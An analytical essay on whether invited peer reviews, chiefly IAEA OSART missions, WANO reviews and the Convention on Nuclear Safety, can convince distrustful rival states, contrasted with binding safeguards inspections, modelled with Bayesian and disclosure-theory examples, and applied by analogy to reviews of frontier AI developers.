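# Can invitation-based peer review reassure rivals, or does it only improve practice?

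## Two purposes of a review: helping the host and convincing outsiders

In an invitation-based review, outside experts examine an organisation or state only if it asks them to and agrees the scope. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and polices civilian nuclear energy, has run such reviews since 1982, sending Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to nuclear power plants at the request of the plants' governments. A similar practice has since developed in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, give government institutes access to some models for testing before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this testing in Britain, and CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre called CAISI until autumn 2026, does it in the United States.

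Suppose a frontier developer invites experts to examine its safety work. The experts read documents, interview staff, test a model and report that the work is sound, with a few suggestions for improvement. The developer publishes the report. A hostile government reads it, knowing that its own country would suffer if the developer's systems failed or if the developer were hiding something. The government may not be able to tell from the report whether the developer is careful, whether it was careful only where the experts looked, or whether the experts went easy on a company they liked.

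The host is the plant, company or state under review. A rival is a state that does not take the host's word and would be harmed by the host's failure or deceit. Assurance is evidence that gives an outsider good reason to believe a claim about the host, even if the outsider does not trust the host. It is more than reassurance, since a report that calms the host's friends may give a rival no reason to change its mind. Better practice does not automatically produce assurance, and a review can provide assurance without improving practice. An inspector who counts a plant's uranium and finds none missing has provided some assurance, but the plant runs no more safely than before.

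### Who reads the report

The host reads a report to find out what to fix. It knows its own plant and can check each finding against the facts, so precise criticism is more useful to it than praise. For example, the IAEA said that its team reviewing two small research reactors at Esfahan in Iran had recommended making the safety committee independent of the reactors' management. An operator can act on that advice even if no one else hears of it.

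Friendly outsiders, such as local residents, customers, allied governments and the operators of other plants, cannot judge the host's work themselves but have no particular reason to think the host is lying. In August 2025 an OSART team spent about two and a half weeks at Rooppur, Bangladesh's first nuclear power plant, before its first unit began operating. IAEA (2025) described the operator as committed to improving safety but with work still to do on fire prevention and the supervision of plant operations. Residents who assume the staff answered the team's questions honestly learn from this that specialists have examined the plant, and they learn where those specialists want changes.

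A rival cannot make that assumption. The host may have steered the experts towards its best work, or it might have buried a bad report. Praise in the report rules out neither, so a rival will also look at the terms of the visit: who chose the team, who could enter which rooms and who could edit the draft. Iran's neighbours across the Gulf are an example of such readers. In 2010 an invited IAEA team commended the regulator that oversees Bushehr, Iran's first nuclear power plant. NTI's *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)* records that three years later the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia voiced concern about the plant's safety at a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. They were reacting to an earthquake, so the episode doesn't show whether the review had convinced them. It shows that a state can have a serious stake in a foreign plant without any say in how that plant is reviewed.

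Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), a safety review mission should give the host organisation a chance to improve and give the host country's authorities an independent assessment of the plant. Other member states benefit mainly by learning of good practices they can copy. The aims do not include convincing a foreign government that distrusts the host.

### Two kinds of visit from the same agency

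Unlike its safety reviews, the IAEA's safeguards inspections are meant to convince distrustful governments. They are legally binding and are designed to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They also take place on a far larger scale than the safety reviews. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

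The IAEA's founding Statute, in force since 1957, empowers the agency to apply either its safety standards or its safeguards to a state's nuclear activities when that state asks. But states that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons agree to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities for as long as they remain in the treaty. Such a state therefore consents to safeguards once, when it takes on the obligation, whereas it consents to a safety review each time one takes place. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1972 model text for safeguards agreements under the treaty. The table compares the OSART guidelines with this model agreement and the Statute.

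| | Invited safety review (OSART) | Safeguards inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A fresh request for each mission, with no duty to ask | A binding agreement that lasts as long as the state is party to the NPT |
| Who sets the scope | The host and the IAEA's team leader, at a meeting 12 to 18 months beforehand | The agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use; routine access extends only to agreed points and records |
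| Who picks the inspectors | The IAEA's team leader, who takes nobody from the host country | The IAEA's Director General proposes them and the state may object; repeated refusals can go to the Board |
| Who reads the findings | At first the IAEA, the host, its regulator and its government; others after 90 days, unless the state asks to keep the report restricted | The state and IAEA staff; the Board may receive details, and the IAEA publishes general conclusions each year |
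| What follows a bad result | Recommendations, a follow-up visit and, if progress is poor, advice to invite the team again | The Board can demand urgent action and report the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly |

The left-hand column makes sense if the host and visitors want the same thing. A reactor accident would ruin the operator first, so the operator has its own reasons to want hidden faults found. The IAEA accordingly describes an OSART mission as "neither a regulatory inspection, nor an audit" but an exchange of experience between professionals. A member of the plant's own staff sits in on the team's daily meetings and points out where the team's information may be wrong or incomplete. Under the guidelines, reviewers should hold open discussions with plant staff rather than interrogate them. These are sensible ways for colleagues to get the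 facts right, but none of them would suit a search for something the plant's management had decided to hide.

Diversion is different because a state that secretly moves uranium into a weapons programme gains from doing so. Under the 1972 model agreement, safeguards therefore aim to detect diversion in good time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. This includes diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not show that anyone is building a bomb.

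Their basic tool is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 15. Its books should show 105 kilograms. If a physical count finds 104, the missing kilogram is "material unaccounted for". The agency reports that figure with its limits of accuracy, since measurement errors alone can make the count differ from the books. Because the books belong to the state, which could falsify them, inspectors also take their own measurements, obtain duplicate samples and, where the detailed arrangements allow, fix seals and install surveillance equipment. They may also make some routine visits unannounced, at randomly chosen times.

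Safeguards have limits too, and several of them protect the host. Inspectors normally give between a day and a week of notice. To go beyond the agreed points, the agency must consult the state and obtain its agreement, and a dispute over access can go to the Board or an arbitral tribunal. The agency must also guard commercial secrets and may not publish what its inspectors learn about a particular plant. The two columns are therefore closer on confidentiality than one might expect. They differ in who can receive the details, because the Board consists of 35 member states, which may include the host's rivals.

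The two systems also treat a refusal differently. Under the model agreement, the Board may act once it concludes that the agency cannot confirm the absence of diversion, without proving that a state has diverted anything. A state that shuts inspectors out therefore gives the Board grounds to act against it. A plant that never asks for an OSART mission breaks no rule and triggers no procedure. If it hosts one and then neglects the findings, the pressure on it is still mild. When there are ten or more issues and more than half show insufficient progress at the follow-up visit, the guidelines provide for the IAEA to recommend that the state invite the team back a year later.

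Iran has received both kinds of visit. In 2010, at Iran's invitation, senior regulators from seven countries reviewed only the regulation of the Bushehr plant. IAEA (2010) praised the dedication of the regulator's staff and advised the government to make the regulator independent by law and give it more employees. The government also requested the later mission to the Esfahan research reactors, where a five-member team spent eight days and found that the operator had improved safety. The team's leader saw the request itself as a sign of commitment. The operator intends to ask for a follow-up in 2027.

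Relations over safeguards went very differently. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its agreement, citing repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites. A year later it passed the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. By then inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, and the Board stated that the agency could not verify that none of Iran's material had gone to weapons. It added that Iran could not unilaterally suspend or amend its agreement. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). It did so because Iran had failed to cooperate with a long investigation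 into traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

None of this contradicts the safety reviews, because the safety teams were assessing whether Iranians ran and regulated their reactors well, while the inspectors were trying to find out where the uranium was. A government worried about an Iranian weapon could accept all of the Esfahan findings and be no less worried. The inspections gave other states a formal statement, from a body that Iran did not control, of what nobody had been able to check. Binding inspections did not bring quick results here, since fifteen months passed between the finding of non-compliance and the report to the Security Council.

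An AI developer may face both kinds of question. A rival might fear that the company is careless, in which case the company has its own reasons to want the fault found. But if the rival fears that the company or its government is hiding a dangerous system, the reviewers would be invited by the same people the rival suspects.

### The five parts of a review

Every review has five parts: an invitation or other legal basis, a scope, reviewers, a report, and consequences. Each part affects both what the host learns and what a rival can believe, often to different degrees.

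A host that has asked for a review is more likely to take the advice than one that has had a visit forced on it. A rival cares more about what else the host was free to do, including not asking or waiting for a better moment.

The developer in the opening example might reasonably want the review's scope to centre on the model it plans to release next. A foreign government may care more about a model the developer keeps for its own use, or about the developer's work for its home country's military, and would learn nothing about either from a favourable report on the first model.

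Expert reviewers are less likely to be independent. People who have run a reactor or trained a large model will notice things that a diplomat would miss, but they also tend to come from the same profession as the staff under review and may hope to work with them again.

In an OSART review, the host plant and its regulator comment on the draft report before the team leader finishes it. Many hosts then post the report on their own websites, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, but the state may keep it restricted. The IAEA publishes the good practices that the team noted immediately after the mission, without waiting for that decision.

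A bad result can lead to anything from a repaired valve to a referral to the Security Council. A host that wants to improve may need only a list of faults and a date for the return visit. A rival will also ask what consequences the host would have faced after a bad result, and whether it could have avoided them by ending the review early or declining the next one.

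## How an invited nuclear safety review runs, and what changes afterwards

An OSART mission takes two and a half to three and a half years from the first letter to the last visit. The plant's operator asks for one through the national regulator or another government body, which writes to the IAEA 18 to 24 months before the review. The letter names the plant, suggests dates and may propose a scope. The plant, its parent utility or the regulator must commit to pay for the review, although eligible countries can draw on an IAEA fund, according to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*.

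### Preparing for the team

An IAEA team leader and a deputy then spend about three days at the plant and settle the scope with its managers. Under the IAEA's guidelines, the team can adapt the review to the host's needs, but a mission to an operating plant should still cover all ten standard areas, including leadership, training, maintenance, radiation protection and accident management. Whether it covers other areas depends on the plant's circumstances, such as a plan to run it beyond its original lifetime. The review does not cover security against theft and sabotage, except where security and safety measures interfere with each other.

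During the same visit, the two leaders teach the plant's staff how the reviewers work, with practical exercises on site. The plant may also send someone to watch a mission elsewhere. Its staff then assess their own plant against the IAEA's safety standards, using the worksheets the reviewers will use. For each area, they write three or four pages on how the plant meets the standards, where it falls short and what they are doing about it, including the money and people committed. The results can go into an advance information package, which the reviewers should receive at least a month before they arrive.

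Managers have a reason to be frank in this exercise. If they report a gap, its causes and a plan to close it, and the team agrees that the gap is real and the plan reasonable, the final report lists the gap as a "self-identified issue".

Much of a mission's benefit may therefore come before the reviewers arrive. Staff have a year or more to compare their work with the standards and fix any faults. Faults fixed in that time never become findings, so statistics on findings don't include this improvement. The long notice is less welcome to a sceptical outsider, because the reviewers see a plant whose staff know the questions and have had a year or more to prepare.

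### From an observation to a finding

The two IAEA leaders bring up to 16 outside reviewers, each with at least ten years in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory or managerial post in the area under review. Up to three observers from plants that plan to host their own mission may join them. The plant assigns each reviewer a counterpart, often a senior official, who arranges interviews and finds the right specialists.

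After an opening meeting and a tour of the plant, the reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch them work. They generally spend more than half of the review in the field, according to the IAEA brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. The guidelines give priority to direct observation because a plant can have excellent written procedures that its staff do not follow. At four each afternoon the reviewers go through the day's facts with their counterparts and try to agree on them. At five the whole team meets to compare concerns.

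To write a finding, the reviewers first group similar facts. Suppose they find three outdated procedures in a control room and see an operator working from memory. They might state the underlying problem in one sentence, that the plant does not keep its operating procedures current, and explain in another how this could affect safety. They would then recommend that the plant keep its procedures current, leaving the method to its managers. Each finding must cite a paragraph of an international standard, which stops reviewers from imposing the habits of their own plants. At least one supporting fact should concern what people did, and the reviewer's counterpart at the plant should have agreed to the facts.

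Reviewers classify their findings as recommendations, suggestions or good practices. They use a recommendation for something the plant "should" improve and a suggestion for something it "should consider" improving. A good practice is an outstanding and proven programme, activity or piece of equipment that other plants could copy. The reviewers give no overall mark, and the IAEA says that a mission does not attempt to evaluate a plant's overall safety performance. Two plants with ten recommendations each could therefore differ greatly in safety.

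On the last day the reviewers present their findings to the plant's management and the regulator. The plant manager already has the team's technical notes, and the host can comment again on the draft report. These checks catch mistakes, especially when reviewers have relied on interpreters or translated documents, but they also give the host several chances to press for a softer finding. One of the guidelines' tips for interviewers is "Do not provoke or criticise the senior management". This is sound advice for getting people to talk, but it also fits a wider reluctance among peers to criticise. An outsider who reads only the final report cannot tell whether anyone softened a finding.

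### The return visit

The follow-up visit usually takes place 12 to 18 months after the mission and lasts four or five days. The team leader and deputy return with one to four members of the original team. Beforehand the plant writes a page or two on each finding, covering its root cause, what the plant has done and whether it worked. The returning reviewers then place each finding in one of these categories:

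- **Resolved:** the plant has dealt with the root cause as well as the examples that the team saw, and management has checked the result and taken steps against a recurrence. A finding also counts as resolved if it no longer applies, for instance after a reorganisation.
- **Satisfactory progress to date:** the reviewers are highly confident that the plant will finish the job in a reasonable time. Budget commitments, new staff and equipment orders can support this rating, and so can a temporary repair.
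- **Insufficient progress to date:** the plant has done nothing, or its actions and plans do not justify that confidence.

The IAEA analysed the 35 follow-up visits made between 2012 and 2018 and found that plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95% of findings. For 93 visits between 2001 and 2018, it found that the figure was over 97%. NS Energy reported that when a team returned to Mühleberg in Switzerland in 2014, the operator had resolved or made satisfactory progress on every finding from 2012. It had, for example, strengthened the utility's monitoring of the plant and further reduced radiation doses to workers.

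These figures are good evidence that hosts seldom ignore what reviewers tell them, but weaker evidence of how much hosts have finished. A plant that has neglected one of its 20 findings scores 95% whether it has resolved 18 and is making progress on one, or has resolved one and is making progress on 18. The IAEA's announcement of the 2012–2018 analysis gives only the combined share of findings resolved or in progress.

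The IAEA sends members of the original team back to rate progress on their own findings, so that the scope and aims stay consistent. Someone who raised a problem is also well placed to recognise a real solution. But these reviewers are judging whether their own advice worked, and their leaders come from the agency that runs the programme. No separate assessors grade a sample of the findings as a check.

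By May 2022, the IAEA had conducted 213 missions but only 156 follow-up visits. Much of the gap may be due to timing, since follow-ups became standard only in 1989 and some of the latest hosts were not yet due for one. Iran had a mission in 2018 and no follow-up by May 2022, but the pandemic fell in between. Even so, a follow-up normally depends on a further invitation, and a plant that has done little in response to its review has less reason to issue one. The published percentages cover only the plants that invited a follow-up.

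It is also hard to know what the plants would have done without a mission, because the IAEA's figures include no comparison group of similar plants that didn't have one. National regulators might have ordered some of the same repairs. Managers who volunteer for a review may already have been spending money on safety, and the self-identified issues are by definition problems that the plant had found and planned to fix. The figures also don't show improvement over time. The 93 visits include the 35 later ones, so the share was probably a little higher before 2012 than afterwards, although reviewers may have raised harder problems later.

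### WANO's reviews before and after Fukushima

Plant operators also review one another through their own association, WANO, which began these reviews in 1991 and modelled them on those of INPO, the American industry body. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, described a procedure much like an OSART mission, in which a team of experienced peers gathers observations and sorts them into a smaller number of findings. But the station manager is the customer, and the government has no part in the request. WANO measures plants against its own "standards of excellence", whereas an OSART team uses the IAEA's safety standards. WANO's results are confidential, which Wahlström and colleagues thought allowed more openness than an OSART mission, whose often public results lead to "a quite diplomatic report". They also noted that many plant staff see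 a WANO review as just another burden.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A WANO commission proposed changes, and members voted for them unanimously, according to WANO (2015). WANO cut the interval between reviews of a station from six years to four and added a follow-up after two years. It also began to review companies' headquarters, because decisions there about money and staff affect safety at every plant a company owns.

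WANO's reviews also widened in scope. They had concentrated on preventing accidents, and World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported that they would now also cover emergency preparedness and the management of severe accidents. Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO* also lists on-site storage of used fuel, some aspects of plant design and a system of grades among the changes. Design was the most difficult addition. WANO wanted to examine the hazard assumptions behind each plant's design, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that the scope of this work, due to be completed by 2015, was still unsettled. The additions show a weakness in the earlier reviews, in which a plant could have done well without the reviewers ever asking whether its designers had allowed for a large enough tsunami.

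WANO members must now host a review every four years, though some reviews by other bodies can count instead. In February 2016, WANO accepted INPO's reviews of company headquarters as equivalent, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Plants originally requested these reviews, but hosting them is now a condition of membership. One advantage is that reviewers also reach plants whose managers would not have asked.

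WANO's *Peer Review* gives the example of Kansai Electric's Ohi plant in Japan. After Fukushima, its managers put great effort into modifying equipment and rewriting procedures to meet new safety regulations. Without anyone intending it, safety management during shutdown and staff performance got worse. A WANO team pointed this out in 2015. The general manager then told staff that nuclear safety came before everything else, and the station gave managers clearer roles and firmer deadlines. Managers also watched work in the plant, with coaching from WANO reviewers and an INPO evaluator. WANO later noted significant improvements in the areas its team had criticised.

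The review probably made a difference at Ohi. The managers had not foreseen the problem, and the changes they made closely match the findings. But WANO carried out the review, helped with the remedy, judged the result and chose the case for publication. Its account gives no figures for errors or incidents before and after. One of Ohi's reactors returned to commercial operation in April 2018, but this says little about the review's effect, because the plant also had to satisfy the new regulations.

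A stronger test would use a measure that the reviewers do not grade themselves, such as the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. WANO publishes figures on this and ten other aspects of plant performance, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Researchers could compare shutdowns at plants before and after their reviews with shutdowns at plants still waiting for one. By early 2000, half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted a WANO review, which left a large group for comparison, although the early hosts may have been the keener ones.

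None of the evidence from the IAEA or from Ohi rests on such a comparison. Wahlström and colleagues were outsiders, but they were studying the procedure to suggest refinements, and they worked from WANO's documents and conversations with its staff. They did mention that a review of all Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants in the 1990s led the Canadian utility to shut several of them for extended periods. An operator loses a great deal of revenue when it shuts plants, so the decision is better evidence of the review's influence than a rating of satisfactory progress.

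### Reviews of whole countries

Governments review one another's nuclear safety under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty negotiated after the 1986 Chernobyl accident that took effect in 1996. It had 98 parties by April 2026, according to the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). States choose whether to join, but those that do must take part in the reviews.

Every three years each party writes a report on how it meets the treaty's obligations, such as keeping its regulator independent and testing its emergency plans. The other parties read it and send written questions, more than 4,000 of them before the 2008 meeting. Delegates then meet in Vienna in smaller groups, where each country presents its report and answers further questions in confidence. The delegates do not inspect plants, so the review depends heavily on what each country writes about itself. The American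 regulator prepared its report for the 2026 meeting with INPO, according to NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

Representatives of 87 parties attended the 2026 meeting, according to the French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, reported afterwards in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all the participants had agreed that the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. The parties adopt the meeting's summary report by consensus, which presumably makes it hard to single out a country that objects.

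GAO surveyed the parties between October and December 2009 to find out whether they thought the system worked. Of the 64 parties it approached, 32 completed the survey, and these operated 404 of the world's 437 civilian reactors. GAO compared the parties that responded with those that didn't on region, number of plants, length of membership and other characteristics, and found the two groups well balanced. The table gives the answers to seven of the survey's questions, though not every party answered every question.

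| GAO's question | Very or greatly | Somewhat | Little, none or neutral | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How useful is the Convention for nuclear safety worldwide? | 18 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| How useful is it for safety in your own country? | 8 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| How effectively does peer review encourage countries to admit problems? | 13 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| How effectively does it encourage enough technical detail to understand specific safety concerns? | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
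| How much does it limit the Convention that countries may not have resolved earlier issues? | 5 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| How much does the lack of performance measures limit it? | 3 | 13 | 15 | 1 |
| How much does the lack of enforcement limit it? | 5 | 6 | 20 | 1 |

More than half of the respondents told GAO that the Convention was very useful for safety worldwide, but only about a quarter said it was very useful for safety in their own countries. The lower figure may be more reliable, because officials know their own country best. Countries with strong regulators may also have had less to gain.

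The answers to GAO suggest that peer review is better at getting countries to acknowledge problems than to supply the technical detail an outsider would need to assess them. About two-thirds of respondents also told GAO that the Convention was less useful because countries may not have resolved issues from earlier reports. Under the OSART programme, a team returns to the plant to check. The Convention's parties can ask again three years later, but they must rely on another report from the same government.

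These are all governments' opinions of a system they run themselves. GAO also collected examples of change. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the Convention had helped make their regulators more independent. After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss the costs and benefits of stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators. GAO recommended that countries include performance measures in their reports. The State Department generally agreed, but warned it might be hard to find measures that meant the same thing across so many national programmes.

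Parties to the Convention can raise complaints in front of other governments, but the treaty has no sanctions for them to impose. At the 2026 meeting, for example, Britain complained that Russia's continued presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine was preventing Ukrainian authorities from regulating the plant.

According to GAO's report, Russia, a party to the Convention since 1996, was still running 11 Chernobyl-type reactors during the Convention's first 13 years. Western experts considered this design the most dangerous, but Russia's regulators said that upgrades had made the reactors adequately safe. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, which were also parties, permanently shut eight Soviet-designed reactors because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership.

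## How far a favourable report should move a distrustful government

The harder it is for an unsound host to get a favourable report, the more convincing the report is. If almost every host receives praise, a rival learns little from it, however accurate the details. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the rival should learn.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A government that thinks a host equally likely to be sound or unsound puts the odds at 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. After a report arrives:

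new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a favourable report is the chance that a sound host gets one divided by the chance that an unsound host does. A ratio of 1 leaves the reader's belief unchanged. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that evidence with a higher ratio is better news for every reader who is not already certain. A friendly government and a rival should therefore revise their beliefs in the same direction after the same report, if they agree on the ratio. They often won't agree, because the ratio depends on how the host and the reviewers behaved.

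### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A rival gives a host a 0.5 chance of being sound, meaning that it has no serious hidden fault. The host invites reviewers and largely decides what they see. A sound host would get a favourable report with probability 0.95, and an unsound one with probability 0.70, since it can steer the reviewers away from its faults. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. A favourable report therefore raises the odds that the host is sound from 1 to 1.36, and the probability from 0.5 to 0.58.

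If the rival chooses the scope, the sound host's chance of a favourable report stays at 0.95, but the unsound host's falls to 0.20. The ratio of the two chances is then 4.75, and the rival's belief that the host is sound rises to 0.83.

The rival may also doubt the reviewers. Suppose there is an even chance that they would praise the host whatever they found. A sound host then gets a favourable report with probability 0.975 (half of 1 plus half of 0.95), and an unsound one with probability 0.60 (half of 1 plus half of 0.20). The rival's belief now rises only to 0.62, so the rival loses most of what it gained by choosing the scope.

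| | Host steers the review | Rival chooses the scope | Rival chooses the scope but doubts the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable report if the host is sound | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Chance of a favourable report if it is unsound | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood ratio of a favourable report | 1.36 | 4.75 | 1.63 |
| Belief after a favourable report, starting from 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
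| Belief after a favourable report, starting from 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Belief after an unfavourable report, starting from 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A rival that starts at 0.1 is probably closer to a real hostile government, and a favourable report from a review that the host steered barely moves it. Its odds must grow 81-fold to go from 0.1 to 0.9. That would take three favourable reports with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, or fifteen with a ratio of 1.36. Both counts assume that the reports are independent. If the host hides the same fault from every team in the same way, the later reports add almost nothing to the first.

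Criticism from a friendly reviewer should change a rival's belief far more than praise does. In the review that the host steers, a sound host gets an unfavourable report 5% of the time and an unsound host 30% of the time. Criticism is six times as likely if the host is unsound, so it lowers the rival's belief that the host is sound from 0.5 to 0.14. Praise raises that belief by only 0.08, because the rival already expects praise more than four times out of five. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, notes the same effect in Calvert's 1985 model of advice, where advisers are most informative when they go against their known bias.

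An unfavourable report is just as informative when the rival suspects the reviewers of leniency. In the table, the rival's belief after such a report is 0.06 with or without that suspicion, because reviewers who praise everyone never write one. A rival can therefore learn a good deal from a friendly review that goes badly, provided that the host cannot hide the result.

### Why the choice of scope matters so much

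The effect can be large, though the fall from 0.70 to 0.20 in the example may look generous to the rival. Suppose a host's work divides into 20 areas, three of them seriously flawed, and reviewers have time to examine ten. If the host picks the ten, it can choose them all from the 17 clean areas and hide all three flaws every time.

If the reviewers draw ten of the twenty areas at random, they miss all three flaws only when all three flawed areas are among the ten they leave out. The chance of this is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 10.5%, so they find at least one flaw about 89.5% of the time.

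The number of areas examined matters less than who picks them. A host with flaws in three of its 20 areas could open the other 17 and show nothing wrong. Reviewers who picked five areas at random would find at least one flaw about 60% of the time.

These figures assume that reviewers always notice a flaw in an area they examine. If they notice each flaw only 70% of the time, they find no flaws in a random draw of ten areas in about 26% of cases. If a sound host has no flaws and reviewers never raise false alarms, a clean report then raises the rival's belief that the host is sound from 0.5 to about 0.79, compared with 0.90 if reviewers never miss a flaw. When the host picks the areas, a clean report leaves that belief at 0.5.

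Random selection also depends on a complete list of areas. If the host has a twenty-first area that nobody else knows about, it can't be selected in a draw from the other 20. The standard areas of an OSART mission limit the host's choice, but plant staff still have some choice within each area because they arrange the interviews.

A host that is confident of its own soundness should still prefer the harder test. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed roughly that when two parties start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to its own view. In the example, suppose the host puts the probability that it is sound at 0.9 and the rival puts it at 0.1. The host should expect the rival's belief to rise to 0.12 on average after a review the host steers, and to 0.30 after one that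 uses the rival's scope. The rival expects the harder test to make the host more pessimistic, so both could sincerely agree to it.

A host that knows it has a serious fault would prefer the easier test. The rival may therefore learn something from the host's choice of test before any reviewer arrives.

### When silence is bad news

Two economists concluded in 1981 that a seller with verifiable information can't gain by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may leave the label blank, but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so on the label. Buyers then know that a blank box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also does better by labelling the box, and so on down. Only a seller with an empty box has no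 reason to label it, so buyers take a blank label to mean no apples. By the same reasoning, they take a label that says "at least six" to mean exactly six.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but not misstate them. A buyer who can tell when something is missing assumes it is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. In a review, a host that opened 17 areas and kept three shut would lead its rival to expect the worst of those three. If those areas had only minor faults, the host would do better to open them.

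Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman can show the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. A review in which the host picks ten of 20 areas is similar. The selection doesn't fool the rival, but the rival still has no direct knowledge of the other ten.

Neither argument requires trust in the host's character. Grossman assumed a seller who would never meet the buyer again and so had no reputation to protect. If the conditions for these arguments held between rival states, a rival could wait for sound hosts to invite review and think badly of those that did not. The table shows how far the conditions hold.

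| Condition for full disclosure | Between rival states |
|---|---|
| The host cannot lie | Holds for things that trusted reviewers measure themselves, but not for what staff tell them |
| Disclosure and checking cost nothing | Rarely holds, since visitors may learn trade or military secrets |
| The reader knows that the host has the information | Often fails, since a host may not have run the relevant test |
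| The reader can tell that something is missing | Holds only if the rival knows of every site, model or programme |
| Everyone agrees on what looks good | Holds for reactor safety, but a state may not want to reveal a military weakness |
| The reader assumes the worst about silence | Plausible for a hostile government, less so for the general public |

People may not be sceptical enough for the argument to work even when the other conditions hold. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which senders with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders judged this fairly accurately and withheld more when they expected to get away with it.

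### Innocent reasons for silence

Hosts can also keep quiet, even when the reader is perfectly sceptical, if some of them have innocent reasons for silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders don't know whether the manager has any news. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call the result a "benefit of doubt" because shareholders no longer have to assume the worst from silence, so some managers with bad news stay silent too.

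*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing after bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test. Similarly, if an AI developer publishes no result on whether its model can help build a weapon, the test may have gone badly, or nobody may have run it.

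Secrets have a similar effect for a different reason. Dye's 1985 paper deliberately excluded information that is valuable to competitors, but Verrecchia had already modelled a cost of disclosure in 1983. In that model, a manager releases news only if it is good enough to pass a threshold (Zhu, *Verrecchia (1983)*), and the threshold rises with the cost (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). The hosts that stay silent therefore include some whose news is fairly good, but not good enough to justify the cost of revealing it. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) later developed a theory of selective disclosure for managers who hold both kinds of information.

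Secrecy is a better excuse for an unsound host when more sound hosts have real secrets to protect. Suppose half of all hosts are sound, 30% of the sound ones refuse a full review to protect secrets, and every unsound host refuses and gives the same excuse. The likelihood ratio of a refusal (sound to unsound) is then 0.30, so a refusal lowers the rival's belief that the host is sound from 0.5 to 0.23. In Grossman's model it would fall to zero. If 80% of sound hosts have such secrets, it falls only to 0.44, so a refusal is very weak evidence that the host is unsound.

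This is a serious difficulty for military sites and for the most advanced AI models, where even a careful host has much to protect. Making secrets easier to protect would therefore help a rival in two ways. More hosts with sound practices could open up to review, and a refusal from any other host would be more suspicious.

Zhu adds that disclosure may do a developer less harm as the information ages. A developer might then open an old model to reviewers while keeping its current one closed. A rival would be right to give the developer some credit for opening the old model, but secrecy about the new one would be just as easy to explain innocently as before.

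### Assurances that cost nothing

Much of what a rival hears about a host is unverifiable, including the host's own promises and a reviewer's opinion that the staff seem committed to safety. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making them and they matter only by changing what the listener believes. Kydd's 2003 paper traces the theory to a 1982 article by Crawford and Sobel. The theory's central result is that cheap talk is credible only if speaker and listener have some interest in common, or if the speaker has nothing to gain by misleading the listener. For example, two people trying to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be.

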